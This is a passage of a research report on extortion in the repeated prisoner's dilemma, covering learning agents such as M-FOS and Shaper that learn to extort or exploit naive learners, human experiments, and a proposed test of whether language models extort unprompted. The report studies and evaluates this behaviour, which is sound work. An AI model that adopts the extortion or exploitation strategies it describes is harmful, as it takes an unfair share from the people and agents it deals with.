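- M-FOS gets −1 when it cooperates with a cooperator and 0 when it defects, so an average of −0.71 means that it defected in 29% of the rounds.
- The opponent then averages 0.71 × (−1) + 0.29 × (−3) = −1.58.
- Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of −2, M-FOS gains 1.29 and the opponent gains 0.42. The ratio is about 3.1, so χ is about 3.

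If the opponent sometimes defected, a strict extorter would have needed a larger extortion factor to reach the same score. M-FOS still fell short of the −0.5 limit. One possible reason is that very large demands leave the opponent so little to gain from cooperating that it learns the best reply slowly by gradient steps.

Lu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this kind of extortion. The claim is sound if it means they were the first to show a learning algorithm arriving at a policy that closely matches Press and Dyson's, but an earlier algorithm may already have produced an extortionate policy. *The Good Shepherd* appeared three months before the M-FOS paper, although Khan and colleagues describe the two as concurrent. In that paper, Balaguer and colleagues did not describe their result as extortion, but their policy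 may well have been extorting learners. When Khan and colleagues trained a policy by the same method, it averaged −1.0 against a naive learner's −1.3, so both players did better than under mutual defection and the trained policy gained more. LOLA is older still, but Meulemans and colleagues showed only in 2024 that it extorts with a long look-ahead.

### Exploiting an opponent that learns too slowly

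The naive learner's −2.14 against M-FOS is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Strict extortion cannot push a best-responding victim below that guarantee. In Lu and colleagues' plots of one run, M-FOS did so by playing tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switching back and forth between an extortion-like policy and one that defected.

The learner takes one gradient step per episode. When M-FOS switches to defection, the learner's best reply is to defect too, but a single step moves its policy only part of the way there. It still cooperates much of the time and receives −3 whenever it does. Before the learner stops cooperating, M-FOS returns to the extortion-like policy, which makes cooperation the better reply again.

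To see how much the learner can lose, suppose M-FOS alternated between an episode of extortion with χ of about 3 and an episode of constant defection, while the learner always cooperated. The learner would average (−1.58 − 3)/2 = −2.29, and M-FOS would average (−0.71 + 0)/2, or about −0.36. The real learner sometimes defected, so both players' scores were less extreme.

Whether M-FOS exploited the learner in this way depended on the optimiser. The learner's score of −2.14 came from training M-FOS with PPO. With the genetic algorithm, the naive learner averaged −1.69 and M-FOS about −0.75, so both did better than under mutual defection, and the learner gained about a quarter as much as M-FOS. The co-player's score is therefore at least as useful as the extorter's for telling extortion from other kinds of exploitation.

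M-FOS also beat learners in repeated matching pennies, where extortion isn't possible because the game is zero-sum. It won an average of 0.20 points per round from a naive learner by repeatedly drawing it into a predictable pattern and then playing the winning reply. LOLA moved towards random play against the same learner and won almost nothing.

In chicken, the outcome depended on who committed first. LOLA tended to go straight after a single update, which forced most learners to swerve. M-FOS swerved too, averaging −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy instead of starting from a random one, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. Two LOLA players averaged −85.96 each, so they crashed about 86% of the time.

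### When both players try to shape each other

Two M-FOS players averaged −1.01 each, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation, and their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. Two fixed extorters with χ = 3 would have ended in mutual defection, because each player's gain can be three times the other's only if both gains are zero.

Meulemans and colleagues first trained players against naive learners, and the players learned to extort them, even when starting from constant defection. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative. They explain that cooperating more is the best reply to an extorter, so as both learned, each player's extortion pushed the other's policy towards cooperation.

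Learning-aware players that met only each other from the start of training never escaped mutual defection. According to Meulemans and colleagues, such players cannot observe anyone learning, so they never find out that returning cooperation makes a co-player more cooperative. A group that mixed naive and learning-aware players reached cooperation. Lu and colleagues' training schedule had a similar effect: M-FOS faced only naive learners at first, and other M-FOS players gradually replaced them.

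Weis and colleagues found the same sequence in models that adapt within an episode through in-context learning. They froze the weights of a model that had learned to find the best reply to random memory-one players. A second model trained against it learned to extort it, even though the victim could adapt only to moves from the current episode. When two such extorting models trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, both within episodes and over training.

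The models learned to cooperate only when they had to work out whom they were facing. In the main experiment, each model played half its episodes against another learning model and half against random memory-one players, and cooperation emerged. When Weis and colleagues removed the memory-one players, or kept them but told each model whom it was facing, the models ended in mutual defection. Without a reason to infer the co-player's strategy from its moves, a model doesn't learn to adapt in the way that an extorter can exploit.

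M-FOS cooperated with itself but took advantage of every other method in the tournament, so cooperation between equally capable players does not protect weaker ones. Human players sometimes punish an extorter even when doing so lowers their own payoff, but none of the other methods learned to do this. According to the article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, when M-FOS maximised the average payoff of both players instead of its own, it steered every opponent tested into full cooperation, and mutual cooperation became the only outcome. The same ability to shape a learner can therefore lead to equal or very unequal payoffs, depending on the objective.

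### Larger games

Lu and colleagues also tried M-FOS in Coin Game, which resembles the red-and-blue coin example in the previous section, except that the players move around a three-by-three grid to reach the coins. In this game, b = 1 and c = 2. The learner's policy was now a neural network, and M-FOS could use only the record of past play. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62.

Khan and colleagues later found two problems with this game as a test of shaping. First, a skilled player could collect all the coins before a new learner reached any, which kept the learner from learning anything. Second, the positions of players and coins often revealed who had just defected, so a player could retaliate without remembering what had happened.

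Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, replaces M-FOS's two networks with one. Its memory carries over between episodes, so it can respond both to the co-player's recent moves and to how the co-player has been changing. They tested it in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, using sampled moves instead of exact payoffs.

| Trained player | Its average | Naive learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | −0.1 | −2.8 |
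| **M-FOS** | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| **Good Shepherd** | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| **Another naive learner** | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Khan and colleagues call the policies of all three shaping methods extortion-like. But Shaper and M-FOS pushed the learner's payoff below what mutual defection gives, so their results are exploitation in the broad sense, not strict extortion. Shaper came close to the most exploitative result possible, which is 0 for itself and −3 for the learner. Only the fixed Good Shepherd policy left the learner better off than mutual defection.

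Another experiment stopped the co-player from learning by freezing its policy after two episodes, so there was no longer any point in rewarding it for cooperating. Shaper switched to constant defection whether the frozen policy was cooperative or not, and averaged −0.8 to the co-player's −2.0. A version without memory of earlier episodes didn't adjust, and averaged −1.25 to the co-player's −1.75.

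Results were quite different in a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players with a limited view move around a grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two players interact, the mix of coins that each has collected sets its probability of cooperating. Shaper averaged 22.44 points per episode and the naive learner 21.49, while two naive learners got 5.56 each. If we treat 5.56 as the payoff for mutual defection, Shaper's gain over that payoff was only about 1.06 times the learner's. M-FOS and Good Shepherd earned less than the learners they were shaping.

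Shaper did this by collecting most of the coins early, especially the defect coins. This left the learner with mainly cooperate coins, which it earned points with and came to prefer. Shaper raised both players' scores by limiting the learner's options, which a player can't do in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

The training method also had a large effect. In the grid game, M-FOS earned 15.49 when Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which try out random variations of a policy, but only 7.42 with reinforcement learning. Meulemans and colleagues identify a flaw in M-FOS's reinforcement-learning rule. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game changes the update only slightly, but the updated policy then affects every game in the batch. The M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the current episode and largely misses this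 influence on later games. Players trained with it defected against naive learners from the start, while players trained with a corrected rule first got the learner to cooperate and then exploited it towards the end of the meta-episode.

All these methods need extensive training before they can shape an opponent. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each type of opponent, and their conference slides list generalisation to different opponents and games as future work. Garcia Segura and colleagues later adapted M-FOS to language models. Khan and colleagues tested generalisation on a small scale by pairing shapers that had trained only against naive learners. In the grid game, two Shaper players averaged 16.48 points each and two M-FOS players averaged 16.25, but when Shaper played M-FOS, they averaged only 7.32 and 5.08.

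## When does extortion fail?

Press and Dyson say in their title that their strategies dominate any evolutionary opponent, meaning a player that changes its strategy only to raise its own score. Extortion works best when a fixed extorter plays a long game against one such opponent. It can be unprofitable against other opponents, including other extorters.

### Extorters in a population

Two extorters end up in permanent mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected. Starting from mutual cooperation, two copies of the χ = 3 strategy from the worked example take about seven rounds on average to reach mutual defection.

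Extortion can spread only so far when players copy successful strategies, because extorters do poorly against each other. Suppose everyone in a large population plays everyone else, and each player either always cooperates or extorts with χ = 3. When extorters are rare, they play almost only cooperators and average 3.73 points to the cooperators' 3, so others copy them. As extorters become more common, they play each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they make up four-ninths of the population. Everyone then averages about 2.52 points, less than the 3 they would average if everyone cooperated. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites an estimate by the biologist Manfred Milinski that extortion would level off at about 40% among human players.

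Even this mixture is unstable. Hilbe and colleagues (2013) showed that constant defectors, tit-for-tat players and players using win-stay, lose-shift can all invade it. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Against an extorter with χ = 3, it averages 1.45 points to the extorter's 2.36, but two players using it earn 3 each. The extorter therefore earns more in a population of two, but Hilbe and colleagues found that win-stay, lose-shift earns more once the population exceeds 1 + χ players, or four in this example.

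In simulations where any memory-one strategy could appear by mutation, extortion was more common than chance would predict only in very small populations, of up to about ten players. In a population that small, holding a rival's score down helps a player almost as much as raising its own.

Hilbe and colleagues report that Adami and Hintze independently reached the same conclusion with the conventional payoffs, using both equations and simulated agents. Adami and Hintze also discussed players that carry a recognisable tag and extort only those without it, so they avoid the losses from extorting each other. In a commentary on Press and Dyson's paper, Stewart and Plotkin had asked whether such strategies could arise by mutation and remain dominant. Becks and Milinski (2019) recount in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* that Stewart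 and Plotkin later showed that generous strategies come to dominate evolving populations.

Extortion can still help cooperation get started. A lone win-stay, lose-shift player among constant defectors cooperates every second round and averages 0.5 points per round, so it cannot spread. An extorter among defectors earns 1 point per round, the same as they do, so its strategy can spread by chance. Once extorters have replaced most of the defectors, cooperating starts to raise a player's payoff, because extorters reciprocate some of the cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift can then take over if the population is large enough. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, tit-for-tat helped populations leave mutual defection in the same way.

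Extorters do much better if they and their victims belong to separate populations, because extorters then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled host organisms and the symbionts that live inside them. An extorting host makes its symbionts cooperate, but it can then earn even more by always defecting, until the symbionts adapt. Extortion therefore lasted only if the hosts evolved more slowly than the symbionts. In one such case, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call the slower-evolving side's advantage the Red King effect.

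### Learning paths that lead to full cooperation

A victim that cares only about its own score will, under fairly broad conditions, end up cooperating fully with a fixed extorter. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, define an adapting path as a series of strategies, each earning the victim more than the one before, that ends only when no change would raise the victim's score. Press and Dyson predicted that such paths lead to unconditional cooperation and checked this numerically. Chen and Zinger later proved it for some prisoner's dilemmas in which future rounds count as much as present ones. Miyagawa and colleagues extended the proof to games in which future rounds count for less.

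Because the extorter ties the two payoffs together, any change that raises its payoff also raises the victim's, so Miyagawa and colleagues could analyse whichever payoff was easier. They found that the victim never loses by raising any of its four probabilities of cooperating after a given outcome. Raising its chance of cooperating in the first round can lower its payoff at first, but not once the other four probabilities are as high as is useful. Every path therefore ends with a victim that cooperates in the first round and after each outcome that can follow.

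The proof requires T + S to be greater than 2P, as it is with the conventional payoffs (5 > 2). It also assumes that the extorter never changes its strategy and that every change the victim makes is an improvement. It puts no limit on how long the path takes. Human players may run out of time, misjudge which changes help them, or care about more than points.

### Experiments with people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The program used one of four fixed strategies: extortion or generosity, each with a strong (χ = 3) or mild (χ = 1.5) factor. Each conventional point was worth 10 euro cents.

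The extorting programs outscored the students but earned less than the generous programs. Strong extortion averaged 1.92 points per round and mild extortion 2.08, while strong generosity averaged 2.37 and mild generosity 2.35. Strong extortion would have earned 3.73 if the students had always cooperated. But they cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extortion, compared with 68% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

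Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10% less often lowered a student's score by about 0.11 points per round and the program's by 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that wanting equality had affected their decisions. But the students also cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in only 22% after it had defected. Anyone who habitually reciprocates will cooperate less with an extorter, even without meaning to punish it.

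*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested two other possible explanations: that 60 rounds were too few, and that the students believed they were playing a person. Its 256 students faced either the strong extorter or the strong generous program from the 2014 study. Half played about 60 rounds and half about 500, and half of each group knew their opponent was a program.

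| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Program that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| **60** | No | Generous |
| **60** | Yes | No significant difference |
| **500** | No | Generous |
| **500** | Yes | Extorting |

Extortion scored higher than generosity only when the students played a long game and knew that they faced a program. In those games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. The students' cooperation rate against the extorter rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the 500-round games where students didn't know that they faced a program, cooperation with the extorter fell over time.

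Even in the condition where it did best, the extorter averaged slightly less than the 3 points that mutual cooperation yields, though it averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. The students cooperated about equally often with both programs (68% and 65%), so extortion scored higher mainly because a generous player bears most of the loss when its opponent defects.

### Power and bonuses

The programs in these two studies could not choose whether to extort. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) examined when people choose to do so. One student played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others for 60 rounds. In some groups, the first student could also replace one of the two every ten rounds with another student, who had been waiting and earning nothing.

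A central player counted as an extorter if it cooperated at least 10% less than its partners while they still earned more by cooperating. Of the 29 central players who could replace partners, 13 were extorters, compared with one of the 17 who couldn't. The extorters averaged 2.71 points per game and their partners 1.61. In groups with replacement but no extorter, central players and their partners both averaged 2.21.

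When a partner cooperated half the time or less, central players replaced it in 51% of cases, compared with 17% for more cooperative partners. The ability to replace partners gave central players a means of pressure that the ordinary two-player game lacks, so their behaviour was closer to an extorting threat than to strict extortion. They still scored less than the 3 points they would have earned from full mutual cooperation.

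In the experiment reported in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), refusing extortion also risked a large loss, which groups could avoid only by reaching a joint contribution target. They elected representatives who contributed less than their share and got other groups' representatives to make up the difference.

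Becks and Milinski tested whether an outside reward could have a similar effect. They paired 102 students for 49 rounds. Fifteen pairs had no bonus for outscoring the partner. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in another 18 pairs, either player could. The bonus was larger than the roughly €9 that an average player in those pairs earned from the game itself.

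Without a €10 bonus at stake, players cooperated in 55% of rounds and averaged 2.31 points. With either kind of bonus, they cooperated in 35% and averaged about 1.9. When only one player in each pair could win the bonus, ten of the 18 eligible players won it. Becks and Milinski identified 19 players with extortion-like behaviour across the two bonus conditions. Excluding the bonus, these players earned less than the generous players in pairs with no bonus. Extortion was profitable only because the €10 more than made up the difference.

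Becks and Milinski's evidence for extortion is weaker than evidence from a program whose probabilities of cooperating are known. They selected players who had outscored their partners and whose partners had not lost by cooperating, then tested whether these players' payoffs followed the pattern of extortion. Selecting players this way makes that pattern more likely to appear. They acknowledge that the behaviour was not strict extortion in Press and Dyson's sense.

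### Why the experiments disagree

The 2014 and 2016 results for fixed programs conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding under similar conditions, and extortion won only when they changed both the length of the game and what the students knew. Length matters because the extorter's moves are partly random, so players need many rounds to discover that cooperating raises their payoff. But length doesn't fully explain the difference, because students in the 2014 study learned to cooperate with equally complex generous programs within 60 rounds.

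Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine than from another person. Refusing extortion also achieves less against a program that cannot change than against a person, who might respond by offering better terms. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because students who were told that they faced a program could have been acting for either reason.

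When people choose their own strategies, success also depends on whether the extorter has a reason to persist. An extorter facing a constant cooperator could do better by always defecting, so the two strategies are not in equilibrium. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. The power to replace a partner and the €10 bonus changed what players stood to gain or lose, which may be why extortion lasted longer in the experiments that used them.

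### Refusing until the extorter yields

Press and Dyson expected that a victim who understood the situation might refuse to cooperate in the hope that the extorter would lower its demands. Researchers call this refusal disciplining. With χ = 3, a victim earns 1.91 points per round by giving in, 1 by refusing, and 3 once the extorter switches to fair cooperation. Refusing earns more than giving in if the extorter switches before about 55% of the game is over.

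The same calculation gives 84% for χ = 10 but only 23% for χ = 1.5. Larger demands are easier to resist because the victim gains less by giving in.

None of these experiments shows an extorter yielding. The programs couldn't change, and players who refused to cooperate with a powerful partner were often replaced. In Becks and Milinski's study, victims defected often enough to reduce the extorters' earnings, but the extorters were no more likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. When only one player could win the bonus, the extorters became less likely to return it. The bonus may explain why they persisted, so it is unclear whether extorters would yield without one.

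### Unbending strategies

A victim can also choose a fixed strategy that makes fairness the extorter's most profitable option. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) calls a strategy unbending if an extorter's own payoff falls whenever it raises χ and does not depend on the scale parameter φ. An extorter then does best by lowering χ to one, which turns its strategy into tit-for-tat.

Generous strategies are unbending. The generous player and the extorter each force a linear relation between the two payoffs, so the payoffs lie where the two lines cross. Raising χ moves that point down the generous player's line, and both players earn less. Another unbending strategy is PSO Gambler, which a machine-learning search produced. It cooperates every time after mutual cooperation, about half the time after it cooperated and its opponent defected, never after it defected and its opponent cooperated,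 and 12% of the time after mutual defection.

The table shows the extorter's average payoff against three fixed opponents. The generous strategy is the factor-of-three strategy from the earlier comparison.

| Extorter's χ | Constant cooperation | Generous strategy | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **2** | 3.50 | 2.60 | 1.99 |
| **3** | 3.73 | 2.50 | 1.91 |
| **10** | 4.13 | 2.38 | 1.84 |

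The extorter still outscores an unbending player, and the unbending player loses points by resisting. At χ = 3, the generous player averages 1.50 points and PSO Gambler 1.30, compared with the 1.91 they would get by always cooperating. Resisting benefits a player only if the extorter cares about its own total score and adjusts to improve it. An extorter that wants only to finish ahead, like a player competing for Becks and Milinski's bonus, has no such reason to stop extorting.

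If both players adapt, the outcome depends on who concedes faster. A victim that adapts to raise its own score will drift towards full cooperation, as Miyagawa and colleagues' proof implies, while an extorter that does the same will drift towards fairness. Chen and Fu modelled both processes together and found that unbending players could enforce fairness even when they learned quickly, provided they remained partly unbending.

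Extortion is weaker still in prisoner's dilemmas where T + S is less than 2P, which Miyagawa and colleagues' proof excludes. Chen and Fu give the example of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an extorter with χ = 2 averages −0.45 points and its opponent −0.23. Both players score below the mutual-defection payoff, so the two-to-one relation means the extorter loses about twice as much as its opponent.

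Unbending players also restrain extortion in populations. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) placed constant cooperators, extorters and PSO Gamblers, which are unbending, on a ten-by-ten grid, each playing its four neighbours. When an individual died, its neighbours competed to fill the space, and higher scorers had a slight advantage. At χ = 4, their approximation gives long-run shares of about 39% for PSO Gambler, 36% for constant cooperation and 25% for extortion. Raising χ further helped extorters at the expense of constant cooperators but barely changed PSO Gambler's share. Without PSO Gambler, extorters with a large enough χ could reach half of the population. Chen and colleagues chose the three strategies in advance, so the result doesn't show how often unbending strategies would arise on their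 own.

### Does extortion at least promote cooperation?

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Milinski argues that extortion can be understood as fundamentally prosocial, because it gives the other player a reason to cooperate. There is some theoretical support for this. Two players together earn 4 more points per round from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and an extorter with χ = 3 and a fully cooperative victim still get 91% of that gain.

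People cooperated much less than this. In the 2014 experiment, strong extortion and its human opponents obtained only about 30% of the possible joint gain, compared with 79% for strong generosity and its opponents. In Wang and colleagues' long games against a known program, the figures were about 65% for extortion and 75% for generosity. In both studies, extortion did better than permanent mutual defection, but generosity produced more for the two players together.

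The Foundation objects that this cooperation is inequitable, because one player takes most of the gain in a game that gives both the same options. The unfairness also leads some people to sabotage the arrangement and may make them less willing to play again. Becks and Milinski asked their students whether they would like another game with the same partner, on a scale from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). Partners gave generous players an average rating of 2.0, and gave extorters 5.1 when only the extorter could win the bonus.

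## What would show that a language model extorts without being trained to?

A test for zero-shot extortion must show that the language model made cooperation its co-player's best reply, kept the larger share of the gain, and worked out how to do so without being told. The payoffs can be enough to establish the first two. The third depends on what the prompt contained and what the model may remember from its training data. The test below uses Press and Dyson's payoff relation and several published controls, but this report introduces the grades of prompt and the conditions for passing.

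### Four grades of prompt

Since a model's training data may include Press and Dyson's strategies, a success proves more the less the prompt says about extortion.

| What the prompt tells the model | What extortion would show |
|---|---|
| **Maximise your score** | Discovery, if controls make recall unlikely |
| **Be aggressive** | Discovery of a method, but not of the aim |
| **Extort the other player** | Recall of a known strategy and the ability to apply it |
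| **Use these probabilities** | Execution only |

The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) is close to the first grade. It asks the model to maximise its payoff by choosing blue or yellow, and never names the game. An even more neutral prompt would list the payoffs without telling the model to maximise anything. If the model still extorted, that would be evidence of inclination as well as ability.

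Willis and colleagues used prompts of the second grade. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), they gave agents aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions. The obvious aggressive strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect every time, so a model that extorted instead would have found a less obvious one. But the goal of taking advantage of the co-player would have come from the prompt. Prompts of the third grade use the word "extort", which points directly to the published strategies.

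The fourth grade is harder than it looks because the χ = 3 strategy requires a model to cooperate with probabilities such as 11/13 and 7/26. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ranging from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably, even when shown its earlier choices, but access to a random-number generator brought their choices much closer to the stated probabilities.

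A model that fails at this grade may therefore understand extortion but be unable to randomise. But extortion doesn't require randomness. A player can keep a running total of the imbalance from the earlier worked example (three times the co-player's gain minus its own). It defects when the total is zero or more and cooperates when the total is negative. Defecting never raises the total and cooperating never lowers it, so the total stays between −7 and 12 whatever the co-player does. Over a long game, this forces the three-to-one ratio. Against a constant cooperator, the player defects in four of every 11 rounds, the same rate as the randomising extorter.

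This running-total rule is also original to this report. Giving some models the rule and others the probabilities would show whether randomising was the obstacle.

### Measuring extortion from payoffs

Many studies of language models in games count how often the model cooperates. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) criticises earlier work for reporting what agents did instead of the decision rule behind it. An extortionate rule can be identified by how the two players' payoffs move together when the co-player changes.

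Suppose the model plays long games against co-players that cooperate at random, each at a different rate. The table gives the average payoffs that three known strategies would produce, with the player's payoff first and the co-player's second.

| Co-player's cooperation rate | Extortion, χ = 3 | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| **25%** | 1.83, 1.28 | 1.69, 1.69 | 2.00, 0.75 |
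| **50%** | 2.56, 1.52 | 2.25, 2.25 | 3.00, 0.50 |
| **75%** | 3.20, 1.73 | 2.69, 2.69 | 4.00, 0.25 |
| **100%** | 3.73, 1.91 | 3.00, 3.00 | 5.00, 0.00 |
| **Slope** | 3 | 1 | −4 |

The slope comes from plotting the player's own payoff against the co-player's. Between the first and last rows, the extorter's payoff rises by 2.73 points and its co-player's by 0.91, which gives a slope of 3. The constant defector's payoff rises by 4 points while its co-player's falls by 1, so the slope is −4. A positive slope means a co-player who cooperates more also earns more.

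Neither a high score nor frequent defection is evidence of extortion. The constant defector scores higher than the extorter against every co-player in the table that ever cooperates. A player that ignores its co-player and defects at random in 4/11 of the rounds defects as often against a constant cooperator as the χ = 3 extorter does, and gets the same result. But if the co-player switches to constant defection, the random player averages 0.36 and the co-player 3.55. The co-player's best reply to the random player is therefore to defect, and the slope is about −2.1. A test with only the constant cooperator would not distinguish this player from an extorter.

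A low score doesn't rule out extortion. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 204 strategies in which a χ = 3 extorter came 202nd and the constant defector 203rd. Both averaged 1.81 points per round, and the extorter won 86% of its matches and the defector 93%. An observer could not have told from their scores or wins that only the extorter was rewarding cooperation.

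The line's position matters as well as its slope, because a generous strategy with a factor of 3 also has a slope of 3. Its line passes through (3, 3), while an extorter's passes through (1, 1).

Requiring a perfect line would be too strict. Suppose a player always responds to defection with defection, and responds to cooperation with cooperation 60% of the time. Against co-players that cooperate at random, its gain ranges from about 2.4 to 3.5 times the co-player's, depending on how often the co-player cooperates. Because this ratio varies, the strategy isn't strictly extortionate, but the co-player still does best by always cooperating. A model passes this part of the test if its slope is clearly above one, its line passes close to (1, 1), and cooperation is the co-player's best reply.

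### Enough rounds

Another way to detect extortion, from the same tournament paper, is to estimate a player's four probabilities of cooperating from its moves and measure how far they lie from the nearest extortion strategy. This works even for players that remember more than one round, but it needs a lot of data. In a 20-round example, the estimates for an extorter with χ = 2 were 1, 0.2, 0.375 and 0, which did not fit the definition of extortion. The true values were 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. In the tournament, each match lasted 2,000 rounds and was repeated 60 times.

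Payoffs are also noisy. In one 100-round game against a constant cooperator, the measured ratio for the randomising χ = 3 extorter has a standard error of about 1.1, so the extorter could easily be mistaken for tit-for-tat or for a much harsher extorter. With 2,000 rounds, the standard error falls to about 0.25. A model that used the running-total rule would need far fewer rounds, because its total imbalance never exceeds 12 points in either direction.

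### Co-players that adapt

At the first grade, fixed co-players can hide a model's ability to extort. A model told to maximise its score should always defect once it detects that its co-player will cooperate regardless. It would then fail the slope test, even if it could extort a co-player that responded to its moves.

The test therefore also needs co-players that learn, such as one that changes its cooperation rate every 20 rounds in whichever direction has been raising its payoff. If the model extorts, this learner should cooperate more over time and average more than 1 point per round, while the model gains more than the learner does. If the learner ends up below 1 point, the result is exploitation in the broad sense.

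A tester can also measure directly what the co-player would have earned by refusing. If everything a language model knows about a game is in its transcript, the tester can copy the transcript partway through and continue it several times, with a co-player that always cooperates in some copies and one that always defects in others. If the cooperating co-player earns more than the defecting one, and the model gains more than the cooperating co-player does, the model was extorting at that point in the game. Testers can't do this with people, because a person remembers one continuation when playing the next. This branching procedure was devised for this report.

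### Recall or discovery

Removing the name "prisoner's dilemma" from a prompt does little to prevent recall, because the payoffs are famous. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested such disguises in other games. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players took turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and won by holding three that added up to 15. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its reasoning summaries. Adding 5 to every number reduced this to 26%, but 99% of the model's moves were still optimal.

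These percentages are minimums, since a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. But they suggest that disguise alone is a weaker control than recording whether the model recognises the game and comparing its play when it does and when it doesn't. Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum, so the results themselves are not evidence about extortion.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger control if it also changes the probabilities needed for extortion. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, and multiplies them by a constant to test the effect of higher or lower stakes. The conventional extortion probabilities work equally well in all these versions, so a model could still rely on memorised numbers.

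Raising only the mutual-defection payoff from 1 to 2 keeps the game a prisoner's dilemma, but the usual χ = 3 strategy no longer gives a co-player reason to cooperate. Against it, the co-player now averages 2 points a round by always defecting and 1.91 by always cooperating. To extort at χ = 3 in this game, a player could cooperate with probabilities 10/11, 1/2, 9/22 and 0, which would mean defecting against a constant cooperator in 18% of rounds, down from 36%. A model that adjusted in this way would have done more than repeat published numbers, although it might still have recalled the general formula and calculated new ones.

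Less familiar games reduce that possibility further. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. A tester could assign payoffs to these rankings, then use Dimou and McAvoy's condition to find which games allow extortion. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) shows that such strategies also exist when players have more than two actions.

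The best available evidence that a language model discovered extortion independently would be extortion at the first grade, in several unfamiliar games, with payoffs for which no published strategy works. Even this would not be proof, because the model was trained on much of the public internet.

### Wording and stated reasoning

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a model's play more than the game does. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs. Every prompt told the model that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, some in prose and others in a bulleted list. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about one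 point.

A single first-grade prompt could therefore make a model appear to be a committed cooperator or a committed defector, so the test needs several equivalent wordings and models from several developers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 38 games, labelled the options with neutral letters assigned at random for each trial, which reduces the effect of any one label. Varying the cover story was also planned, but was not done at scale.

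A model's written reasoning can help show why it defected. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such explanations as evidence that models reason about their opponents instead of relying on memory, particularly when a model adapts as it identifies an opponent's pattern. But an explanation may not reflect what determined the move. In the game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), each agent plans in private, then announces its intended action to the others, and then chooses. This allows a partial check, because an experimenter can compare the plan, the announcement and the choice.

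An extortionate plan should compare what the co-player would earn by cooperating with what it would earn by refusing, and the model's later moves should follow the plan. A plan such as "they keep cooperating, so I can get away with a defection" describes exploitation, because it assumes the co-player won't respond. Testers should also check that the model understands the payoffs, as Fontana and colleagues did in their prisoner's dilemma experiments by questioning the models about the rules.

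### Why trained game agents do not settle the matter

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that findings about trained game agents, including findings on opponent shaping, apply to language models.

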